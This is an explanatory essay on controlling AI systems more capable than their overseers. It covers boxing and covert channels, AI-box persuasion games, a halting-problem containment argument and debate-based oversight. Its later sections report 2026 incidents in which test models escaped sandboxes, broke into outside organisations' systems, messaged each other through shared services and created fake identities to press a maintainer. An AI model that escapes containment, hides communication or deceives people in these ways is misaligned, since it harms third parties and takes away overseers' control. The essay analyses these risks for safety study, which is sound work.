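Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, responded in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* with a list of deposed monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to the "protector" who became Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where institutions or rivals punish serious betrayal. Hanson's argument leaves open whether institutions could punish powerful AI systems in the same way.

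The list of monarchs is weak evidence about intelligence. A commenter on Armstrong's essay observed that we would need to know whether child rulers lost their thrones more often than adults did. If they did not, the gap in wisdom may have made little difference. Another commenter suggested that cleverer agents would make the successes better and the failures worse. In that case, Hanson could be right about the average even if the risk of catastrophe rose.

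Hanson also claims that smarter agents are no more troublesome "all else equal". He lists things that do make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents who can easily coordinate. A more capable AI system might well be better at hiding its actions and at coordinating with other systems, and then all else would not be equal.

Most of the theory depends on three assumptions that may not hold for superhuman AI. The first is that someone can enforce the contract. The threat of a lawsuit can deter a manager from breaking it, but would not deter a system that the police and courts could not restrain.

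The second is that the principal understands the situation nearly as well as the agent. The owner in the example knows that the manager can either work or shirk. Suppose the manager also discovers a way to fake success every time, at a cost of $2,000. Faking earns the manager $18,000 after costs, compared with $10,000 for honest work, and the owner pays a bonus for a worthless project. Economists could easily add this option to the model, but the owner could not have learned of it from the model. Models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent are rare. People who searched for them in 2020 and asked contract theorists for help found only two.

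The third assumption is that agents resemble the people and firms that economists usually study, who want money and can lose it. An AI system might value computing time instead of wages, but if it has copies elsewhere, threatening to shut one down might not deter it. Contracts also rely on shared understanding. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield note in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that contracts between people are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. A contract for a crop of peas may omit what happens if they are rotten. People can often settle this by asking what any reasonable buyer and seller would have meant, but an AI system might not fill the gap in the same way.

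Principal-agent theory is still useful for identifying what to look for, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) recommends it, together with the law of agency, as a framework for confronting the risks of AI agents. But the theory doesn't show in general that weak principals can safely hire much stronger agents. It also doesn't cover what agents later do with their rents. Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusually large rents, since AI systems could accumulate ordinary ones and later use them to gain power.

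### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Some writers argue on theoretical grounds that a simpler overseer cannot control a more complex system. They cite the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. Variety is the number of different states something can be in. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) states the law as requiring a regulator's responses to have as much variety as the disturbances it must absorb, and concludes that unaided human oversight of AI agents "fails structurally".

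Imagine a dial with six positions, numbered 0 to 5. A disturbance moves it from 0 to any of the six. A regulator sees where it has landed and can turn it back by 0, 1 or 2 positions. If the dial lands on 0, 1 or 2, the regulator can return it to 0. If it lands on 3, 4 or 5, the closest to 0 that the regulator can bring it is 1, 2 or 3 respectively, though the regulator can also bring it to 3 every time. Six disturbances and three responses therefore leave at least two possible outcomes. In general, if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same,

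number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

To keep the dial at 0 every time, the regulator needs six responses, unless someone fits a pin that stops the dial from moving past 2. With the pin, only three disturbances remain, so the original three responses are enough and the regulator doesn't need to become more capable.

A single response can also deal with many disturbances if it produces the same outcome in every case. Switching off a machine is an example, and the inequality does not apply there because the condition it depends on is not met. However, restriction and shutdown both have drawbacks, since the pin removes half of the dial's positions and a machine that is off does no work.

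Variety is also different from intelligence. A machine that prints random numbers has enormous variety but no intelligence, while a brilliant system that can answer only yes or no has a variety of two. The law therefore does not imply that the less intelligent party must lose. Neither does Roger Conant and Ashby's later theorem that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, because the model has to cover only what matters for the regulation. For example, a zookeeper who uses a moat to contain gorillas mainly needs to know that they don't swim.

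Telukunta and colleagues leave room for human oversight. They build on the management theorist Stafford Beer, who described how organisations reduce the variety that reaches a manager and amplify the manager's own. For example, a manager may receive only reports of unusual events and act through a large staff. Telukunta and colleagues propose that human variety, multiplied by the amplification that tools provide, should at least equal the variety of the AI agents at their busiest.

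The agents' variety is hard to count. The dial has six known positions, but nobody can list every action available to an AI agent with internet access. Restriction satisfies the law only if it removes the dangerous actions, including ones the developers have not thought of.

### Control without matching intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs, because control takes many forms. Other industries use audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a process when something goes wrong, and rules that give each worker or program only the access it needs. None of these requires an overseer as intelligent as the system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs. They also think a poorly controlled system would make too many errors to be worth using, and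 that a system would have to work well in less critical tasks before anyone let it make important decisions.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that companies in a race may accept those errors, and that armed forces already use AI. A system that makes few errors can also be dangerous. The reply gives the example of chess. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, and for years he maintained that such teams could beat the strongest computers. By about 2013, according to the reply, the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case that depends on speed, and think that in many other fields people already perform close to the best possible level. The reply disagrees, citing protein structure prediction, where AI far surpassed what people had achieved.

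Narayanan and Kapoor are right that control does not always require equal intelligence, as the surgeon's trial shows. Their requirement that systems prove reliable first is weaker. It would catch a system that misreads its instructions, but Volkswagen's cars cheated on emissions tests and passed for years. They regard deception as an engineering problem to address during development and use. That may be true when engineers can detect the deception.

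### Conditions that recur

The cases differ in three respects that seem to explain most of the results.

| Case | Stronger party cares about the weaker | Weaker side has help of similar ability | Weaker side can impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and baby | usually | sometimes, from other adults | hardly |
| Surgeon and court | usually | yes, other surgeons | yes |
| Volkswagen and regulators | not enough | yes, outside engineers | yes |
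| State under sanctions | not necessarily | yes, other states | yes |
| Cotra's heir | unknown | no | no |

A weaker party seems able to control a stronger one either when the stronger party already cares about the weaker one, or when the weaker party has capable allies and can take away something the stronger party needs. The allies must also be independent. Rival surgeons can help a court judge a surgeon because they do not all gain from protecting the defendant, but AI systems built from the same model might share blind spots or aims.

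In the institutional cases, the weaker side also survived its failures. Volkswagen deceived its regulators for years and they could still punish it, while Edward V had no second chance to choose a protector. Institutions for controlling experts developed over centuries of frauds, botched operations and betrayals, most of which did limited damage. Hinton thinks people might still manage to make AI benevolent "because we're still in control". Courts, rivals and penalties that could restrain AI systems would likewise be much harder to build after people lost control.

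## Where arguments for boxing hold and where they fail

Courts and penalties work only on a party that has something to lose. A strong enough barrier would contain an AI system even if it had nothing to lose, whatever its goals and however much more intelligent it was than the people overseeing it. A few barriers are that strong, but most of the ones developers use are not.

### From a tax program to an oracle

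The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the basic difficulty in 1973, in "A Note on the Confinement Problem". He imagined a customer who gives private financial data to another person's program, for example to calculate taxes. The customer wants the result but does not want the program's owner to get the data. Lampson listed ways the data could leak even if the program could not send messages openly. The program could store the data for its owner to collect later, or encode it in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, so that another program on the same machine could read the slowdowns as a message. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, because it used something that was not intended to carry information.

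One remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. For covert channels, the customer could fix the program's pattern of computer use in advance, which wastes computing time. A less wasteful option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

Lampson's program did not need to be intelligent, because its owner did the planning. In 1993 the writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge considered a prisoner who could plan for itself. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of its own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters.

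In "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a more specific proposal, an "oracle" AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They considered physical isolation, rules for staff and ways of shaping the oracle's motives, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous. In the same year, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy restated Lampson's problem for AI as that of preventing any unauthorised exchange of information, whether through an intended channel or a covert one. He proposed graded levels of communication, from none to unlimited, and claimed only that a better protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligence while people benefited from the system.

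### Which barriers weaken as capability rises

Some encryption methods hold however intelligent the attacker is, while others might fail against a more capable one. In a one-time pad, the sender combines a message with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key. A four-letter coded message could then equally well mean "stay" or "flee", because each word has a key that would turn it into those coded letters. A superintelligence that intercepted the message could only guess. The widely used RSA system relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. Nobody has proved that this is hard for ordinary computers, so a cleverer attacker might find a fast method.

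Some barriers around AI systems hold however capable the system is, because they rest on physics. A one-way optical link has only a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so even a highly intelligent system cannot send a signal backwards through it. Keeping something out of the box altogether is similarly robust. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Anthropic's engineers point out that a model cannot leak passwords that never enter its sandbox, however inventive it is.

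Other barriers rely on mathematical proof. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system core, does exactly what its specification requires. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. Ordinary operating systems have tens of millions of lines, and nobody has proved anything comparable about them as a whole.

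Most sandboxes depend on nobody finding their flaws, so they weaken as AI systems become more capable. A common type is the virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who had a model called GPT 5.6-Cyber try to escape from one. He had expected it to succeed, and "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt". He concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine offers too many places to attack, and that even harmless features such as a display add more.

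Physical isolation and formal proof also have limits, because they protect only against what people have included in their model of the machine. Klein's proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly. Five years later, other researchers showed that programs running on common memory chips could alter data they had no permission to touch. In 2015 a team in Israel got two unconnected computers to exchange information through a physical side effect, though both had to be running hostile software already. A more capable system would presumably be better at finding such gaps.

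Even so, physical limits on a leak can still help. The Israeli team's channel carried at most eight bits an hour. At that rate, leaking a ten-character password would take ten hours, while a one-terabyte AI model would take more than 100 million years to copy itself. Lampson's less demanding remedy, limiting the rate, therefore works better against harms that require leaking a lot of information than against those that require only a little.

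### Answers that people act on

A useful box has to let answers out, and people will act on them. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the extreme case, a "leakproof" simulated world from which no information escapes. Its keepers could not observe what happened inside, so they would get nothing from it. If they did observe it, the systems inside would have a way to influence them.

One reply is to restrict the answers. In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list that people have prepared. Suppose chemists have eight compounds that they consider safe to test, and they ask the oracle which to test first. Its answer carries three bits of information (2^3 = 8). The worst the answer itself can do is waste time on the least promising compound, and this remains true however intelligent or hostile the oracle is.

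The safety argument for a boxed oracle that only chooses among eight options weakens with use. A hundred such answers could form 8^100 different sequences, about 2 × 10^90, and nobody can check that every sequence is harmless. Chemists using the oracle would need some reason to think that its choices cannot combine into something dangerous. The oracle can also only rank options that people have already thought of, which leaves out much of what they would want from a superintelligence. If it designs a new compound instead, the number of possible answers is enormous, and safety depends on whether the chemists can assess the design. That is a problem of oversight, which boxing does not solve, and its difficulty depends on the capability gap between the oracle and the chemists.

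Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed allowing richer answers by changing the oracle's incentives. In their counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. The oracle is rewarded only in those cases, when its keepers later compare the answer with what actually happened and score its accuracy. An oracle that cares only about this reward gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because nobody has read the answers it is rewarded for. But this works only for questions whose answers people can eventually check, and its safety depends on training having made the system care about that reward and nothing else, as well as on the barrier.

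Channels opened for research carry the same risk. *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* argues that giving researchers another way to look inside a boxed system also gives the system another way to influence them. Whether the extra channel is worthwhile depends on how much the researchers learn from it, how capable the system is and how secure the rest of the box is. The benefits of the same tool may therefore outweigh its risks with a weak model but not with a strong one.

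Commercial pressure leads companies to give AI systems more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier the company would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine and makes its developers more productive. Anthropic says that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing. It says it accepts this because the benefits lost by not using the systems grow as they improve.

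### Persuading the gatekeeper

If a person can open the box, the system may be able to talk that person into opening it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this by playing a boxed AI in two text conversations with people who had said they would not let one out. Each gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could win by refusing, and both let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two. The players agreed to keep the conversations private.

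The outcomes show that text alone can change the mind of someone who was confident it could not, but they are weak evidence of how often it would. Even if the five games were a random sample, three wins would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was not random, because the gatekeepers volunteered, and they were risking money in a game rather than anyone's life. Outsiders cannot read the conversations, so they cannot tell whether the winning arguments would have worked on a trained guard. However, a person played the AI, and a system far better at persuasion would presumably do at least as well with the same gatekeepers.

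Developers can respond by requiring several gatekeepers to agree before the system is released. If each of three gatekeepers would give in 30% of the time, and they decide independently, all three would give in only 2.7% of the time. But if one argument works on all of them, the risk stays near 30%. It is safer to give gatekeepers no means of releasing the system, because then persuading them can't free it, although the people who built the containment may still be able to change it.

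AISI recorded a real attempt at persuasion during tests in 2026, and Schneier (2026) quotes its findings in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly developed software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. This is mildly encouraging, but the maintainer's job was to look for bad code, and an expert could inspect the code that the agent wanted accepted.

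### What the designers have not thought of

Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" (2008) is about the limits of planning. On an Earth whose people are much cleverer than us, the stars start blinking in a pattern, which turns out to be a message from outside the simulation these people live in. The aliens running the simulation are not very bright and think so slowly that people can spend many years studying each part of the message. The humans work out what the outer world is like, hide how much they understand, and eventually trick the aliens into making what they need to act there. The aliens thought the simulation was harmless and its channel to the outside narrow, and they could not guard against deductions they were unable to make themselves.

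The story probably exaggerates how much a mind can infer from a little data. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam might be considering general relativity by the third frame. But three frames are consistent with a vast number of physical laws, and intelligence cannot supply information missing from the frames. In principle, people could limit what a system can infer by telling it very little about the world. Developers currently do roughly the opposite by training models on a large share of what people have written.

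Designers do not have to list every possible escape if they list what is allowed and block everything else. This is an improvement on listing forbidden actions, which fails as soon as a system finds a harmful action that is not on the list. A list of permitted actions fails only if something on it does more than the designers realised, and the weak point is usually a service that the system needs for its work.

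### What the halting problem proves about containment

In "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues claimed to prove mathematically that boxing must fail. They relied on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can always determine correctly whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

Turing's result can be proved by assuming that a program called Halts can always predict whether a given program will stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes a program's code and runs Halts to predict whether that program will stop when given its own code as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that the program stops and stopping if the prediction is that it runs forever. When Contrary is given its own code, the prediction is wrong either way, so Halts cannot exist.

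Alfonseca's team extended this to harm in four steps:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can always say whether any program *P*, given any input *x*, will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, where *T* only calculates and harms nobody. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when *T* stops. Asking Harm about it therefore reveals whether *T* stops.
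4. Harm would then answer Turing's question for every program, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines containment as the task of working out whether a program would do harm and stopping it if so. No general procedure can do the first part, so none can do the whole task. The proof is sound, but it supports a much narrower conclusion than the claim in the title.

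None of the four steps depends on intelligence. The argument assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, but an ordinary laptop can do that too, up to the limits of its memory. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "hello". If the theorem ruled out containing a superintelligence, it would also rule out containing today's software, so it cannot show that containment becomes harder as systems improve.

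The theorem also concerns a single procedure that must work for all programs. Particular programs may be easy to judge, and whole classes of restricted programs are decidable. For example, a program with 20 bits of memory and no further input has only 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible states. If it has not stopped after that many steps, it must have repeated a state and will run forever, so running it for that long shows whether it halts. Real computers have far too much memory for this to be practical, but developers can also impose a time limit or restrict what a program may do.

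Containment also does not require predicting what a program will do. Consider a short program that checks each even number from 4 upward, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes every file it can reach if it finds one. Mathematicians have not proved whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether the program would ever delete anything. Anyone can still contain it by running it on a computer with no files worth keeping. Likewise, a checker can answer "safe", "harmful" or "don't know" and block every program it does not know to be safe. It will reject some harmless programs, but it need never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca's team did show that developers should not expect a test that can determine, for every AI system, whether it is harmless.

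### The containment failures of 2026

Until 2026, arguments about boxing rested mostly on thought experiments. That year OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had reached the internet from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. Many of the sandboxes OpenAI used to train and test its research models had no general internet access, but the models could get software packages through a shared internal service. On May 26, an agent used a weakness in that service to reach the internet. Agents also used the service to leave messages for each other, although they were supposed to work separately, and on July 4 their traffic crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its tests, but by July 8 agents had found another way out. Over the next several days they broke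 into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, looking for answers to a cybersecurity test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced its models' role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert on July 19 had led OpenAI to the cause, 54 days after the first unintended internet access and 11 days after the second breakout. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know of its significance.

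Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, until Anthropic found the six runs on July 23 and 24. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed either. The models had internet access because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, although the test instructions told them they were in a simulation without it.

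Detection was much faster in a third case, on September 20, when an OpenAI agent got through a gap in a training sandbox's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

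Most of these details come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists outside help from the security company CrowdStrike and from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk. But James Mickens, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), said the public cannot fully verify the companies' explanations, though he called them plausible. The public record may also be incomplete. In September, Glyn Moody (2026) reported on Techdirt that OpenAI agents had used an old German-language wiki as a message board in May, and that OpenAI seemed to have known long before this became public.

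### Capability or operator error

At Anthropic, the models got out because of operator error. The connection was open, so they had no barrier to defeat, and they broke into the organisations' systems with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Capability still mattered, since a model unable to break into anything would have done little harm with the same connection.

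The models also differed in what they did when there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Three cases are too few to establish a trend. When Anthropic later repeated the Mythos 5 case in simulation, it found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at concerning rates.

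The cause of the escapes at OpenAI is harder to settle. Its agents combined several previously unknown flaws to get out, and got out again after a repair. That took considerable skill, but the agents were also unusually persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. A less persistent model with the same skill might not have used it to escape.

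Security specialists have mostly emphasized the operators' mistakes. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, who believed that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped this way with suitable software around it. He thought people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had more secure sandboxes. Ptacek wrote this the day after OpenAI's first disclosure, before the company published the details. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew this could happen and did not take basic measures to prevent it.

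Better security might well have stopped these agents. But capability may still have mattered, because mistakes of this kind are common and earlier models had not turned them into intrusions at other companies. As models improve, smaller mistakes become enough to allow an intrusion. The test Schneier reported suggests that a standard virtual machine can already be inadequate even without an unusual mistake, because a small gain in skill at each step of an attack can sharply raise the chance of a breach.

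Some responses would rely less on flawless barriers. In October, *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the security industry was looking beyond traditional sandboxes. It quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calling for contained systems whose behaviour people can observe and whose limits they can test. In December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace with what AI systems can do. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring and summer support this argument. The September case is a partial exception because detection worked, although the stopping mechanism failed.

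### Green's assessment of sandboxing

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) sets out to judge other people's arguments about AI safety. He harshly criticizes OpenAI's security. By his account, the company did nothing when one of its teams saw an agent posting messages in May, acted only when the service crashed, and then rebuilt it without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. This suggests that a competent operator could have done much better with ordinary sandboxes.

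But Green also identifies a danger that stronger sandboxes around each agent would not remove. In a passage Willison quotes, he notes that agents in separate sandboxes found they could leave instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He compares this to the two halves of a computer worm: a message that takes over an agent, and an agent that carries the message to the next one. Email, shared documents and messaging services could carry instructions in the same way between personal assistants run by different people.

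A thousand sandboxes that share one service are not isolated from each other, because an agent that finds a way out can tell the rest. Inside a company, developers can cut off the shared service or guard it as part of the barrier. They cannot do either for assistants already in public use, whose job is to read and reply to messages from outside.

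## How a weaker judge can check a stronger system

Chemists who receive a compound from a boxed AI system have to assess a design that none of them could have produced. Their best hope is that checking work is often much easier than producing it. Researchers have tried to use this difference in scalable oversight, a set of methods intended to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger system.

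### When checking is easier than producing

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes most people a while, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check the answer. The difference in effort between finding factors and checking them grows with the size of the number. In 2020 a team of researchers factored a 250-digit number, which would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check their answer in a fraction of a second, and the check would be just as reliable if the factors had come from a hostile superintelligence.

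A weaker judge can also check a formal proof. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack equal balls. Referees spent years on it and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then rewrote the proof in a formal language so that a fairly simple program could check every step. They finished in 2014. The program needed no mathematical insight, but it could confirm only that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. Before a program could check that an AI system's software is safe, someone would have to define "safe" precisely.

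Checking a system's work is sometimes no easier than producing it. Suppose an AI system proposes a pension reform that it says will raise a country's living standards over forty years. The results would come too late to correct a mistake, and so much else would have changed by then that people might still disagree about what the reform had done. A judge would have to assess the system's reasoning about economics, politics and population, which may take nearly as much ability as making the plan. If the system is trying to mislead the judge, checking the plan may even be harder than making it, because the judge has to rule out every possible flaw when the system needs to hide only one.

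*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares these cases with classes of problems in computer science. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time. People can supervise many tasks they could not perform themselves, such as a robot's backflip, because they recognise success when they see it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for tasks where people can't recognise success, such as the pension plan.

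### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems of about equal ability each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and only that system wins. Researchers hope that systems trained to win will learn to be honest, because a liar's opponent understands the subject and gains by exposing the lie.

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them, but Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 78,500, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice has to split it again, and after at most 20 rounds they reach a single number that she counted wrongly. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether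 one number is prime. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no way to win.

They also prove a general result. Let H be a judge that works in polynomial time and outputs 1 if it accepts Alice's answer to a question *q*. With one statement from each debater, Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she can make some statement *x* that the judge will accept whatever reply *y* Bob makes. Without Bob's reply, the judge could settle only questions in NP. Longer debates add more alternating statements. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

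In theory, the debaters can be vastly more capable than the judge. But they must be close to each other in capability, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. The judge must also be able to settle the final point correctly. Debate depends most on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true.

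Irving and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a weaker judge can check a stronger system through debate. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, and some arguments use concepts the judge doesn't have. On questions that involve chance, one debater, Alice, could describe a simulated future in which each chance event is plausible but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. If she reported 100 coin tosses that all came up heads, her opponent, Bob, could point to the total, but Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always such a clear sign.

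"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. An honest debater and a liar, who could both see the whole digit, then took turns choosing which pixels to show it. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could change its answer during the debate. The judge's only disadvantage was that it could not see the rest of the picture.

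### Early experiments with a hidden text

In later work on written debates, researchers also created the gap between judges and debaters by hiding information, usually a story that only the debaters could read. In 2022 trials, debates of one or two turns between humans did not noticeably help the judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with language models.

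Khan and colleagues had two language models debate for three rounds, each defending a different answer to a question about a science-fiction story. The models could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after reading a debate. Language-model judges improved from 48% to 76%. The researchers also tested "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer, the wrong one in half the cases. With consultancy, human judges were right 78% of the time and model judges only 54%.

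When the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, debate judges became more accurate, because this helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. In consultancy, the same selection made judges less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, but Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depended on the genuine quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story.

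Hiding the story from the judge is also a poor way to simulate a gap in ability. The judge could have understood the crucial passage, so an honest debater only had to find and quote it. When a grandmaster shows a beginner a chess position, the beginner can see the whole board but still can't tell why one move is better than another, and the grandmaster may have no short piece of evidence to point to.

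Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Most of the judges were weaker models than the debaters. Debate was better than consultancy on every kind of task. But on tasks where judges had the same information as the debaters, such as the mathematics, logic and science questions, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone, and the weakest judge did better without it. On tasks where the debaters could read an article that the judges normally couldn't see, judges did best when they were given the article.

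Beating consultancy is also a fairly low standard, as Kenton and colleagues point out, because the lone adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. So they looked separately at cases where the adviser was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. In these cases, judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. With debate, judges were much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen wrongly, though somewhat more likely to reject its correct answers. That may be a good tradeoff for training, since rewarding wrong answers teaches a model to give more of them.

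### Debates with nothing hidden

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested more capable models than earlier studies had available, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The paper compared this setup with one in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The table shows the change in the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

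| Debater / judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairs, including the one with by far the largest gap in solving ability. But the size of the gap did not predict whether debate helped. In both the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, the debater solved about nine percentage points more problems than the judge, but debate helped only the Qwen judge. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's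 claims instead of just repeating them. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found no measurable benefit from continuing the debate after a single critique, so the theoretical benefits of longer debates did not appear here.

Human judges may benefit from debate more consistently than weaker AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. People chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. A single adviser did not help. When groups decided by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

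These are real improvements, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise was not statistically significant in their test.

Their results with weaker AI models as judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The tasks were very different from those in the study by Elasky and colleagues, whose title seems to conflict with these results. A judge can test a critic's objection to a program or puzzle by working through the steps, but when a claim is about an unfamiliar technology, the judge can assess little except how convincing each side sounds.

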